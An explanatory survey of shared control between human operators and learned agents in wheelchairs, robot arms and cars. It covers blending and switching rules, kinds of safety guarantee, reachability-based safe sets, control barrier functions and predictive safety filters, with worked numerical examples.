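# Shared autonomy between humans and learning agents with provable safety guarantees

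## What does it mean for a person and a learned agent to share control safely?

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated agent both influence the actions of one system, such as a car, a robot arm or a wheelchair. The field grew out of remote control and robotics, and much of the recent work concerns agents that learn their behaviour. Researchers want the person to keep meaningful influence over what the machine does, and they want to prove that the machine will not do certain things, such as hit somebody.

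*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) gives the example of a wheelchair that has to cross a room to an exit in the opposite corner while a robot vacuum cleaner moves around the same floor. The user steers along the obvious route, which carries a high chance of a collision. An automated agent also issues steering commands, and it has data the user lacks on how the cleaner tends to move. The agent's own route is safe but strays far from what the user asked for. The chair therefore follows a compromise that is safe enough and departs from the user's wishes as little as possible.

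The *operator* is the person who gives commands to the system or can take it over. An operator can steer into danger because they are tired or cannot see the danger from where they sit. The agent can also be wrong, and if it overrode every command, any safety would come from taking away the operator's control.

### From undersea arms to learned agents

Engineers worked on this problem long before they used learning agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person and a computer could divide the work of running undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. These vehicles are teleoperators, machines that extend a person's senses and hands to another place. Divers were reaching the limits of depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off underwater jobs alone. Thomas Sheridan's group at MIT favoured a middle course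 called supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer short instructions, watches it carry them out and steps in when necessary. In one of the group's systems, an operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt, start the program, and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. The group also distinguished two ideas that are still in use: *sharing* control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, and *trading* control, where one hands the task to the other.

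Sheridan (1989) covered applications of shared control in space, nuclear power, surgery, mining and aid for disabled people, and *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) adds rehabilitation robots, flight simulators and driver assistance. For cars, the standards body SAE rates automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). Shared control matters most in the middle of that scale, according to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), where software handles both steering and acceleration while a driver has to keep supervising.

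In Sheridan's day an engineer or operator wrote out the computer's part step by step, whereas a *learned agent* is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience. *SAPS* (2026), for example, combines an operator's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Engineers cannot check such a network by reading its rules, because nobody wrote them. Further training changes the network, so earlier test results may no longer apply. An agent that learns while operating also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, therefore want guarantees that cover the learning period as well as the finished controller. They add that any such guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure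 in the problem statement.

### States, constraints and safe sets

To prove anything about the wheelchair, an engineer must first describe it mathematically. The *state* is information sufficient to predict what happens next, here the positions of the chair and the cleaner. An *action* is a command the system carries out at one moment, such as "move one square north". A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The operator also has a policy in this sense, though no operator could write theirs down.

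When the results of an action are uncertain, as they often are, the usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Suppose the chair is close to the cleaner. If the chair moves forward, the cleaner rolls into the same square with probability 0.1, and if the chair waits, there is no collision. A policy that moves forward or waits with equal probability has a collision probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 at that step. Once the policy is fixed, an engineer can calculate the collision probability for the whole journey.

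Other models do without probabilities. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write the next state as

x′ = f(x, u, d),

where x is the present state, u is the action and d is a disturbance. The disturbance stands for everything the model fails to predict, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor. The engineer may know nothing about d except that it stays within certain limits.

A *constraint* is a condition the system must satisfy no matter how well it does its task, which makes it stronger than a penalty. Suppose an agent maximises its points, gaining one for every minute it saves and losing ten for a collision. It will take a shortcut that saves twelve minutes and ends in a collision, because the shortcut scores +2. Brunke and colleagues describe three levels of safety. Penalties are the lowest level, since they only encourage the system to respect the constraint. At the middle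 level, constraints hold with a stated probability, and at the highest they always hold.

The *failure set* contains the states that count as a violation, such as every state in which the chair touches the cleaner. A state outside this set can still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studies a racing car with a computer co-pilot and notes that inexperienced drivers often miss the braking point before a hairpin bend. For a moment afterwards the car is still on the track and has hit nothing, but it can no longer avoid leaving the track.

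A car travelling towards a wall on a straight road at speed v, with a maximum braking rate of a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. A driver 30 metres from the wall can still stop in time. At 15 metres, the car has not yet crashed, but it will hit the wall at about 12.6 metres per second even with full braking. If the car were travelling at 10 metres per second instead, it would need only 6.25 metres and could still stop from 15 metres away.

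The *safe set* contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set forever. The car at 15 metres and 20 metres per second is not yet in the failure set, but it is already outside the safe set. A system that checks only for collisions will detect the problem too late to prevent a crash, so most proofs in this field are about staying inside the safe set.

Hsu and colleagues note that it's usually easy to find some region in which a robot can stay safe. A robot standing still in an unchanging room can avoid collisions by never moving, but it would probably be of little use. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Engineers want the largest region they can justify, because the operator cannot use any safe state they leave out. Working out that region for a real machine is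 a hard problem.

### Ways of dividing control

There are five common arrangements.

- Blending combines the operator's and the agent's commands into one, usually as a weighted average. If the operator steers 30 degrees left, the agent steers 10 degrees right and the weights are equal, the chair turns 10 degrees left.
- Switching gives full control to either the operator or the agent at each moment. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes systems that switch at the boundary between two phases of a task, or when a particular trigger occurs.
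- Filtering puts a *safety filter* between the command and the machine. The filter checks each command and changes it only when it would endanger safety. The command can come from a person, as in the racing car, or from a learned agent.
- Taking over leaves the agent in charge while the operator watches and overrides it when something looks wrong. Each override is an *intervention*, and the same word covers a filter's change to a command.
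- Asking for help reverses the initiative, since it is the agent that decides when to involve the person. The agent may ask what to do or may put forward an action for approval. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary teleoperation and full autonomy, where the machine carries out the chosen action with no separate step in which anyone evaluates it.

Real machines mix these. A car might filter the driver's steering and also let the driver take over from the software on the motorway.

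The safety of shared control depends largely on who makes the final decision. If a software filter makes it, a proof can cover the filter alone, regardless of how good or bad the incoming commands are. If the operator makes it, any guarantee has to include a claim about how quickly and reliably a person reacts. Blending is awkward because neither side makes the final decision, so a proof has to cover the combination.

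### Four kinds of guarantee

Papers in this field use the phrase "provably safe" for several different claims, and it's worth separating them.

A *worst-case guarantee*, which Hsu and colleagues call robust, is a proof that the constraint holds for every command and every disturbance within stated limits. It assumes the limits are right. If rain cuts the car's braking from 8 to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at 20 metres per second doubles to 50 metres, and a filter that starts braking 26 metres from the wall will fail even though its proof contains no error.

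A *model-based guarantee* is a proof that a violation has at most a given probability if a stated model, often a model of the operator, is correct. In the wheelchair example, Jansen and colleagues learn a description of typical user behaviour from data, and their guarantee holds if the user behaves as described. Someone who is more tired than the people in the data, or who drives differently, may face a different risk. Guarantees also differ in the period the probability covers. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic constraint for each time step, while Hsu and colleagues define theirs over the system's whole future. Even if every step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation is only about 37%.

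A *statistical guarantee* uses a sample to bound the error rate. If a system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. This assumes that future cases resemble the sample, so a thousand trials on dry roads support no conclusion about icy ones. Hsu and colleagues warn that many dangerous situations are unlikely precisely because they are extreme, so a probabilistic assessment can miss them. People who work on self-driving cars call these rare situations the long tail.

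A *regret guarantee* bounds how much worse the agent does than a reference policy over a whole run, including while it learns. The reference is usually the policy of a *mentor*, a person who shows the right action when the agent asks, so the guarantee assumes that the mentor acts well and is available to answer. Suppose the total regret after T steps is at most √T. After 100 steps it is at most 10, or 0.1 per step, and after 10,000 steps it is at most 100, or 0.01 per step, so the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's. But a small average doesn't rule out a fatal step, so whether the guarantee ensures safety depends heavily on how much regret a disaster adds to the total.

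None of these guarantees is best for every task. Hsu and colleagues think that a guarantee with a small permitted failure probability suits a robot vacuum cleaner, where failures may be acceptable if they are rare enough, but they are much less comfortable with one for driving. A system with a worst-case guarantee prepares for every possible disturbance, so it may rule out actions that would nearly always have been fine.

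### The operational design domain

Every guarantee above has conditions attached, and the car industry calls a system's intended operating conditions its *operational design domain*. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives SAE's definition, the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". A glossary entry titled *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives a car only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work.

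Hsu and colleagues extend the idea to any autonomous robot. They use it to argue that a safety proof shows a particular system will avoid a particular class of failures under particular conditions. This is their reply to the common objection that such proofs aim for an impossible "absolute safety". Oh and colleagues include the failure set and the available control actions among those conditions, and they compare the guarantee and its conditions to a social contract between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers.

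Under shared autonomy, the conditions of a safety guarantee may have to describe the operator as well. A filter that is safe for every possible command needs no assumptions about what the operator will do, but the wheelchair's guarantee needs a fairly complete account of how its user steers, which is much harder to specify than a speed limit.

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle is safe within its defined conditions and that it detects when those conditions no longer hold. It must then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Handing control back assumes that the driver is awake and has some idea of what is going on. Staying within the defined conditions does not guarantee safety either. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*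 (2023) mention recent events in which systems may have behaved unexpectedly within their stated conditions.

Regulators have begun to write the idea into law. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a human driver (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

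## How can control be blended or switched between a person and an agent?

Under blending, if u_h is the operator's command and u_a is the agent's, the machine carries out the weighted average

u = b·u_h + (1 − b)·u_a,

where the weight b lies between 0 and 1. At b = 1 the operator has full control, and at b = 0 the agent does. Builders of assistive wheelchairs adopted this rule widely, as Trautman notes in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), and much of the research on shared control has gone into finding good ways to choose b.

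### Setting the weight from the inferred goal

An agent can help only if it has some idea of what the operator wants. In *policy blending*, which Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out in 2013, the agent predicts the operator's goal, works out the best action for that goal, and mixes it with the operator's command. The higher the confidence in the prediction, the more weight the agent's action gets.

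The prediction usually relies on Bayes' rule. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, assume that an operator mostly chooses actions that reach the goal cheaply, where cost might be time or distance. In state x, an operator with goal g chooses action u with probability

p(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)).

Here V_g(x) is the lowest cost of reaching g from x, and Q_g(x, u) is the cost if the operator does u first. The difference between them is the extra cost the action adds. Suppose a cup and a bottle are equally likely goals at first, and the operator makes a joystick push that is ideal for reaching the cup but adds one unit of cost for reaching the bottle. Someone who wants the cup is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to make this push as someone who wants the bottle, so the cup's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73.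 A second such push raises it to 0.88. The program has to learn from the operator's inputs alone, because if it also counted the arm's movements, it would treat the agent's own drift towards the cup as evidence that the operator wants the cup.

The next step is to turn the prediction into a weight. In their experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa used

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. Suppose D is 40 cm and the agent's weight equals the confidence. A robot hand 50 cm from the cup gets no help. At 10 cm the confidence is 0.75, so b falls to 0.25. Other designers use the probability of the likeliest goal instead.

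*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) criticizes both measures, because distance ignores the operator's earlier actions and probability only compares the goals on the program's list. If the operator is reaching for the fridge door and the list contains only the cup and the bottle, the cup may get a probability of 95% because the bottle fits even worse, and the arm will pull firmly towards the cup. The paper proposes estimating how well the operator's inputs fit the likeliest goal, and assisting less when the fit is poor.

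Some recent systems leave out the goal and look at whether the two commands agree. In one version of *SAPS*, the agent's weight is

1 − b = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the commands. The agent gets 99.8% of the control when both point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposed. The rule in *BlenDAgger* (2026) likewise gives the operator more control when the commands diverge, and also when the agent is uncertain or the operator pushes hard. This makes sense when a person is correcting an agent's mistake. It's less reassuring when the person is the one making the mistake, because an operator who drives at an obstacle while the agent backs away will get almost all the control.

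### Helping before the goal is clear

Often a program can't be confident about the goal until the operator has nearly reached it, by which time help is worth little. Javdani's group therefore treats the goal as a hidden part of the state. This turns the problem into a *partially observable* MDP, one in which the agent must act without seeing the whole state. (*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) gave the first version.) Solving such a problem exactly is out of reach for a robot arm, so they approximate it with *hindsight optimisation*. The agent chooses the action a with the lowest average cost over the possible goals,

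Q(a) = Σ_g p(g)·Q_g(x, u, a),

where p(g) is the current probability of goal g.

Suppose an operator is guiding a robot arm toward one of two cups, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. Moving straight ahead leaves 10 seconds of work whichever cup the operator wants. Veering left leaves 8 seconds if they want the left cup and 14 if they want the right one. If both cups are equally likely, moving straight ahead leaves an average of 10 seconds and veering left leaves 11, so the arm moves straight ahead. If the probability of the left cup rises to 0.9, veering left leaves an average of 8.6 seconds, so the arm turns left.

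The approximation assumes that the agent will learn the true goal at the next step, so it underestimates the remaining cost, and the agent never acts just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the operator keeps supplying information anyway.

Two studies compared hindsight optimisation with policy blending. In the first, ten people with robotics experience picked up objects with a remotely controlled arm. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and used the joysticks less, but they felt more in control with blending and slightly preferred it, though the preference was not statistically significant. One participant said of hindsight optimisation, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The second study gave 23 people a harder task, using a joystick to line up a fork with one of three bites of food. The blending system's confidence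 in its prediction was below its threshold for 69% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach it. By then participants had already done the difficult part, turning the fork to point downwards. Blending was no better than unaided control on success or speed. Hindsight optimisation beat both, and this time participants ranked it above blending.

In the second study, when the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place against the operator's efforts. Hindsight optimisation can take collisions into account, but only if the cost function includes them, and the one in these experiments measured only distance to the target. Even a large collision cost would only penalise collisions rather than constrain the arm to avoid them.

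### How two safe commands can add up to a crash

Imagine that the wheelchair is heading straight for a pillar. The operator steers hard left (−1) and the agent steers hard right (+1). Either command would clear the pillar. With equal weights the chair carries out

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

and drives into it.

Unequal weights can fail too. If the chair needs a steering command of at least 0.4 in either direction to get past, the safe commands run from −1 to −0.4 and from 0.4 to 1. The blended command, 1 − 2b, falls between these two ranges for every b between 0.3 and 0.7.

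A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the safe commands form a convex set, every weighted average of two safe commands is safe. For example, if two speeds are both below a limit, so is any speed between them. When the set isn't convex, some weighted average of two safe commands is unsafe. Obstacles tend to produce nonconvex sets because a machine can usually pass them on either side.

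Trautman argues more broadly against linear blending. He models the operator's and the agent's possible routes as probability distributions, adds a term for how well the two routes agree, and looks for the pair of routes that is jointly most probable. Linear blending is a special case in which the program takes the operator's command literally and treats the agent's preferences as a bell curve around one best route. His theorem states that if either distribution has more than one peak, blending is suboptimal for agreement, safety and efficiency taken together.

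In the pillar example, suppose the agent scores the right-hand route 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, while the operator wants to go left. Blending uses only the agent's higher-scoring route, so similar weights cause a crash, a high weight for the agent overrules the operator's safe decision, and a high weight for the operator effectively removes the agent's help. Trautman's method uses the scores for both routes. If the agreement term multiplies the right-hand score by 0.14 because that route conflicts with the operator's choice, the scores become 0.08 and 0.4, and the chair goes left.

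Trautman's theorem is stated a little too broadly, since he concedes that blending remains optimal when the operator's and agent's preferred routes lie close together. He ran no experiments, and his alternative picks the most probable route under a model, which doesn't rule out a bad one. But the objection to averaging doesn't depend on the details of his method.

### Agents that learn to assist

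The methods so far need a list of possible goals or a model of how the machine moves. In 2018, researchers began training agents to assist without either. A common test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. The agent typically can't see the flags, so it depends on the player to know where to land.

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a neural network to estimate each action's value, meaning the total future reward it should lead to. The agent discards actions whose value is too low and executes the remaining one closest to the operator's command. It keeps an action if the difference between that action's value and the worst action's value is at least (1 − α) times the difference between the best and worst values. If four actions have values of 10, 7, 2 and 0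 and α is 0.4, the threshold is 6, so the agent keeps only the first two. If the operator commands the third, the agent executes whichever of the first two is closer to it. Because the agent selects one command instead of averaging commands, it avoids the pillar problem if its value estimates are right.

All 12 people who played with this agent landed more often and crashed less often than they did alone. The human–agent teams also landed more often than the agent alone, but they crashed more often. Reddy and colleagues also tested the method with four people flying a real drone. They described the work as a proof of concept and did not prove any safety guarantees.

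*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) removed the previous method's need for a fixed set of actions and for operator feedback on each attempt. Its agent adds a correction to the operator's actions and is trained to keep the average correction as small as possible while holding a general score, mainly for not crashing, above a threshold. With this help, 16 people landed successfully about 90% of the time.

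This constraint applies only on average, and only with the operators the agent trained with. Since training takes millions of steps, Schaff and Walter used simulated operators, and the results depended heavily on which one they chose. One simulated operator, which imitated human novices, crashed in 99.6% of games without help. It still crashed in 98.8% when helped by an agent trained with a slow-reacting operator, but in only 1.5% when the agent had trained with the novice imitator. Even then, the pair landed at the right spot in only 0.3% of games, so the agent had learned to avoid crashes but little else.

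Later work used diffusion models, the kind of network best known for generating images. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), the agent adds random noise to the operator's command and then removes it with a network trained on expert actions, so the result looks more like what an expert would do. More noise gives the operator more help but less influence, and the designer has to fix the amount in advance.

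*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) kept the diffusion agent but let it act only when, for every possible goal, its action has a higher estimated value than the operator's. If there are nine possible landing sites and the agent's action is better for only eight of them, the operator keeps control. Eight people played Lunar Lander under three conditions. Alone, they landed at the right place in 14.0% of games and crashed in 85.8%. With the diffusion agent always active, they landed in 68.2% and crashed in 3.6%, and many of the remaining games ran out of time. With selective intervention, they landed in 91.7% and crashed in 8.2%.

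McMahan and colleagues also prove what they describe as a safety and performance guarantee. If the operator's actions are nearly the best possible, the operator and agent together earn at least as much expected reward as the operator alone. If the operator's actions are nearly the worst possible, the two together earn at least as much as the agent alone. The theorem doesn't cover operators in between, and it concerns reward, not crashes. In their results, if a correct landing scored +100, a crash −100 and anything else 0, selective intervention would average 83.5 points and the always-active agent 64.6, even though selective intervention led to more than twice as many crashes.

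In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) describe a robot arm that learns tasks such as opening a fridge from repeated use. The arm blends in help when it recognises the task and returns control to the operator when it doesn't. They prove that the arm eventually stays within some radius of the operator's goal. The radius depends on how variable the operator's inputs are and on how closely the task resembles earlier ones. This stability result doesn't guarantee that the arm avoids collisions on the way to the goal.

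Newer systems improve on most of these designs in speed or realism. A diffusion model needs many steps to produce each command, and *FlashBack* (2025) compresses them into one or a few so that the agent can respond in real time. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies learned corrections to delicate work with a real robot. Its simulated operator looks up what real people did in the most similar recorded situations, which requires little data. *SAPS* trains no assistant and relies on its pretrained robot model instead.

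### Switching

Switching is the case where b is always 0 or 1. At each step, the machine carries out either the operator's command or the agent's, so it can't blend two good commands into one that hits the pillar.

The user study in *SAPS* compared switching with two kinds of blending. Fourteen people did tasks in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. Under switching, the operator had full control whenever they touched the controls, and the agent had full control otherwise.

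| Who controls the arm | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blending weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Switching | 65.5% | 77.4% |

Blending the person's and the agent's control equally did not improve the success rate in simulation. One simulated task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the agent's, and a fixed equal split works badly in that situation. The study measured whether people finished their tasks, so it offers little evidence about rare accidents.

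Switching between two safe plans can still cause a crash. If control passes back and forth as the wheelchair nears the pillar, the chair steers left, then right, then left again, and hits the pillar. Each plan was safe only if followed to the end. To prevent this, every command has to keep the chair inside the safe set, no matter who had control the moment before.

A program can also learn when to switch. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) models this as a two-layer MDP. The program chooses whether the person or the agent acts, whoever is chosen picks an action, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. The total penalty includes what happens on the road, the use of the human's time and each switch. At first, the program doesn't know how the drivers behave or how their actions affect what happens on the road.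 It assumes the most favourable possibility consistent with its data, so it tries options it knows little about and drops those that do worse than it assumed.

Their main theorem is a regret guarantee. The reference here is the best possible switching policy, not a mentor. With high probability, the regret after T steps is at most on the order of

L·|S|·√(|A|·T),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where L is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

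On a simulated three-lane road, the program learned to let the machine drive when the road was quiet and to hand over to the human in heavy traffic. The human was also simulated, as a driver who misjudges the penalties for nearby squares. Over 20,000 episodes of 10 steps, the regret grew more and more slowly, as the theorem predicts. But the bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. With about 1,875 states and three actions, it comes to roughly 14.5 million, while hitting another car at every one of the 200,000 steps would give a total penalty of only 2 million.

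Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching doesn't change how the drivers behave, though they acknowledge that real people often violate this assumption. A driver who has been reading email for ten minutes will probably drive worse in the first few seconds after taking over. Their model also doesn't rule out collisions. It only gives them a penalty of 10, compared with 2 for driving on grass, so the program may accept some collisions both during and after learning.

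### Why these rules give no worst-case guarantee

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every command the operator might give. With equal weights, the operator can cause a crash by steering hard left while the agent steers hard right around the pillar. Reducing the operator's weight b to 0.3 would prevent this, because the blended command could then never fall below 0.4. If a wider pillar required a command of 0.8, b would have to be 0.1 or less. In an empty room, the same low weight would take the steering away from the operator for no reason. The right weight therefore depends on the situation, and to choose it the designer must already know which commands are safe there.

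Giving the agent full control makes the machine's safety depend on the agent, and none of the learned agents above comes with a proof that it avoids the failure set from every state. Their value estimates can also be poor in unfamiliar situations. McMahan and colleagues found that theirs performed badly on unseen states unless training began from many random starting positions.

One option is to let the blending weight b vary with the state and compute it from a formal specification. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) does this, giving the operator a low weight where their actions might break the specification. The other is to keep the existing blending or switching rule and check the resulting command before the machine carries it out.

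## How can a filter keep a system safe whatever it is told to do?

Because a safety filter checks the final command, its proof can hold even if the operator is drowsy or the agent has only just started training.

### Why staying inside the safe set is enough

The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in the safe set now. By definition, at least one action keeps it there for the next step, and the filter executes only such actions. The machine is therefore still in the safe set one step later, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The safe set contains no failure states, so the machine never fails.

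Control engineers call a set of states *controlled-invariant* if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside the set. A filter with such a set only has to check one step ahead, because if the next state is in the set, there will again be an action that keeps the system inside. If there are disturbances, the action must keep the next state inside the set for every disturbance within the stated limits, which gives a worst-case guarantee.

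Hsu and colleagues show that a "perfect" filter exists for the largest possible safe set. It changes a command only if the command would take the system out of the set. They also show that the best task policy combined with this filter performs as well as the best policy that respects the safety constraint on its own. A team can therefore train an agent purely for its task and rely on the filter for safety.

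### Computing which states are safe

The standard method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the failure set. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards if the best possible controller takes over. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) },

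where f(x, u) is the next state after action u. In words, V is either the margin now or the best value attainable from the next state, whichever is smaller. The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0.

A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 14 m ahead, so its current margin is 14 m. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs at least 10²/(2·5) = 10 m to stop. It can therefore avoid ever getting closer than 4 m to the obstacle, and V = 4.

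For most machines, nobody can write V as a formula, so a program computes it step by step. The program starts with V = g and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation, and each pass takes one more time step into account. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car's value starts at 14, falls to 13.025 after one pass and reaches 4 after 20 passes. The car stops within those 20 steps, so further passes don't change the value.

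The program has to do this for every state, usually on a grid. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the safe set of a small vehicle on a race track. Its state had five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. A sixth variable with only 20 values would raise that to more than 3 billion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables, unless the problem's structure lets engineers split it up.

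A robot in an unfamiliar building would also, strictly speaking, need a new solution every time its sensors picked up something new, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, and Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested one on problems with up to 80 dimensions in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. But an approximate V does not prove safety by itself, and a later section covers what can still be guaranteed.

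### Intervening at the last moment

A *last-resort filter* executes the operator's command if the next state has V ≥ 0. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest value. For the car, that means full braking.

Suppose the driver keeps asking for an acceleration of +2 m/s². For this car, V equals

h = distance − v²/(2·5),

which starts at 4. After one step of 0.1 seconds the car is 12.99 m from the obstacle and moving at 10.2 m/s, so h = 2.59 and the filter lets the command pass. It also passes the second one, which brings h down to 1.14. A third would make h = −0.33, meaning that the car could no longer stop in time, so the filter replaces +2 with −5.

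The filter accepts the driver's commands for 0.2 seconds and then brakes fully. After half a second of braking, the car is slow enough for the filter to accept one more command of +2, and then the hard braking starts again. Wang and colleagues call this chatter and note that it happens when incoming commands keep pushing the system towards the boundary of the safe set.

It matters which state the filter checks. Oh and colleagues' last-resort rule uses V at the present state, while Wang and colleagues' discrete-time version uses V at the state the command would lead to. In the example, a filter that checked only the present state would compute h = 1.14, accept the third push and then be 33 cm too late. Hsu and colleagues add that a real system must also be safe between time steps. A fast drone could be on one side of a thin wall at one step and on the other side at the next, with no collision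 in any state the filter checked.

### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

A *control barrier function* (CBF) leads to gentler interventions. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative only in safe states, and its value may fall by at most a fraction α of itself in each step:

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

For h to count as a CBF, every state where h ≥ 0 must have at least one available action that satisfies this condition. A machine that starts with h ≥ 0 and takes only such actions keeps h ≥ 0, by the same induction as before. The filter receives the operator's command u_h and executes the closest allowed command, which is the u that minimises (u − u_h)².

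In the braking example, with α = 0.2, h must be at least 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 after the first step. The driver's command of +2 m/s² would give h = 2.59, and even coasting would give only 3.0. The nearest allowed command is about −0.98 m/s², so the car begins to brake lightly. If the driver keeps asking for +2 m/s², the two filters behave as follows.

| Step | Last-resort filter: command (m/s²) | h afterwards (m) | CBF filter: command (m/s²) | h afterwards (m) |
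|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2.59 | −0.98 | 3.20 |
| 2 | +2 | 1.14 | −1.74 | 2.56 |
| 3 | −5 | 1.14 | −2.34 | 2.05 |
| 4 | −5 | 1.14 | −2.81 | 1.64 |

The CBF filter intervenes earlier and more smoothly. The designer sets the trade-off by choosing α. With α = 0.5, h would have to be at least 2 after the first step, and the driver's command would pass unchanged.

Finding h is the hard part. According to Wang and colleagues, there is no general recipe, and most valid CBFs describe a safe set smaller than the largest possible one, so the filter keeps the operator out of some safe states. The safety value function V is itself a valid CBF if it is smooth enough, as Oh and colleagues note, but it has to be computed first.

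Some popular methods are simple because they ignore the machine's physical limits. The high-order CBF, for example, limits how fast the car may approach an obstacle at a given distance. In its simplest form, it allows speeds up to a constant γ times the distance. Wang and colleagues used γ = 2 on their race track, and the resulting "safe" set included many states from which the vehicle could not stay on the track. With the same constant, the car in the example could be travelling at 10 m/s when it is 5 m from the obstacle. To keep obeying the rule, it would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times its maximum.

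Even with a valid h, the filter has to find the nearest allowed command many times a second. For many machines, the continuous-time condition is linear in the command, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. In discrete time, the problem can be nonconvex and too slow to solve in real time, according to *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025).

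A general-purpose solver may also stop without an answer, and the engineer can't always tell whether the solver failed or no safe command existed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) solves this problem when there is one safety constraint and a separate limit on each control input. It gives an exact test for whether an allowed command exists, and an algorithm that finds the best one after examining at most 2n points for n inputs.

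When a filter enforces several constraints, there may be no command that satisfies all of them, even if each can be satisfied alone. For example, a car might need to brake for an obstacle but also avoid braking hard because a truck is close behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions for ruling out such conflicts in advance for linear systems whose constraints have a suitable structure.

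### Keeping a backup plan ready

A *predictive filter* avoids computing the whole safe set. Before the machine executes a command, the filter simulates one step of that command followed by a backup plan. If the backup plan avoids the failure set and ends somewhere the machine can stay safe indefinitely, the filter accepts the command. Otherwise the machine follows the backup plan from the previous step, which has already passed the check.

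For the car, the backup plan is to brake fully until it stops. The filter simulates one step at +2 followed by full braking. In the simulation, the car stops 2.59 m short of the obstacle, so the filter accepts the command. A system on the F-16 fighter jet works in much the same way, continually comparing a simulated recovery manoeuvre with the terrain below. In May 2016 it pulled up an aircraft whose pilot had lost consciousness.

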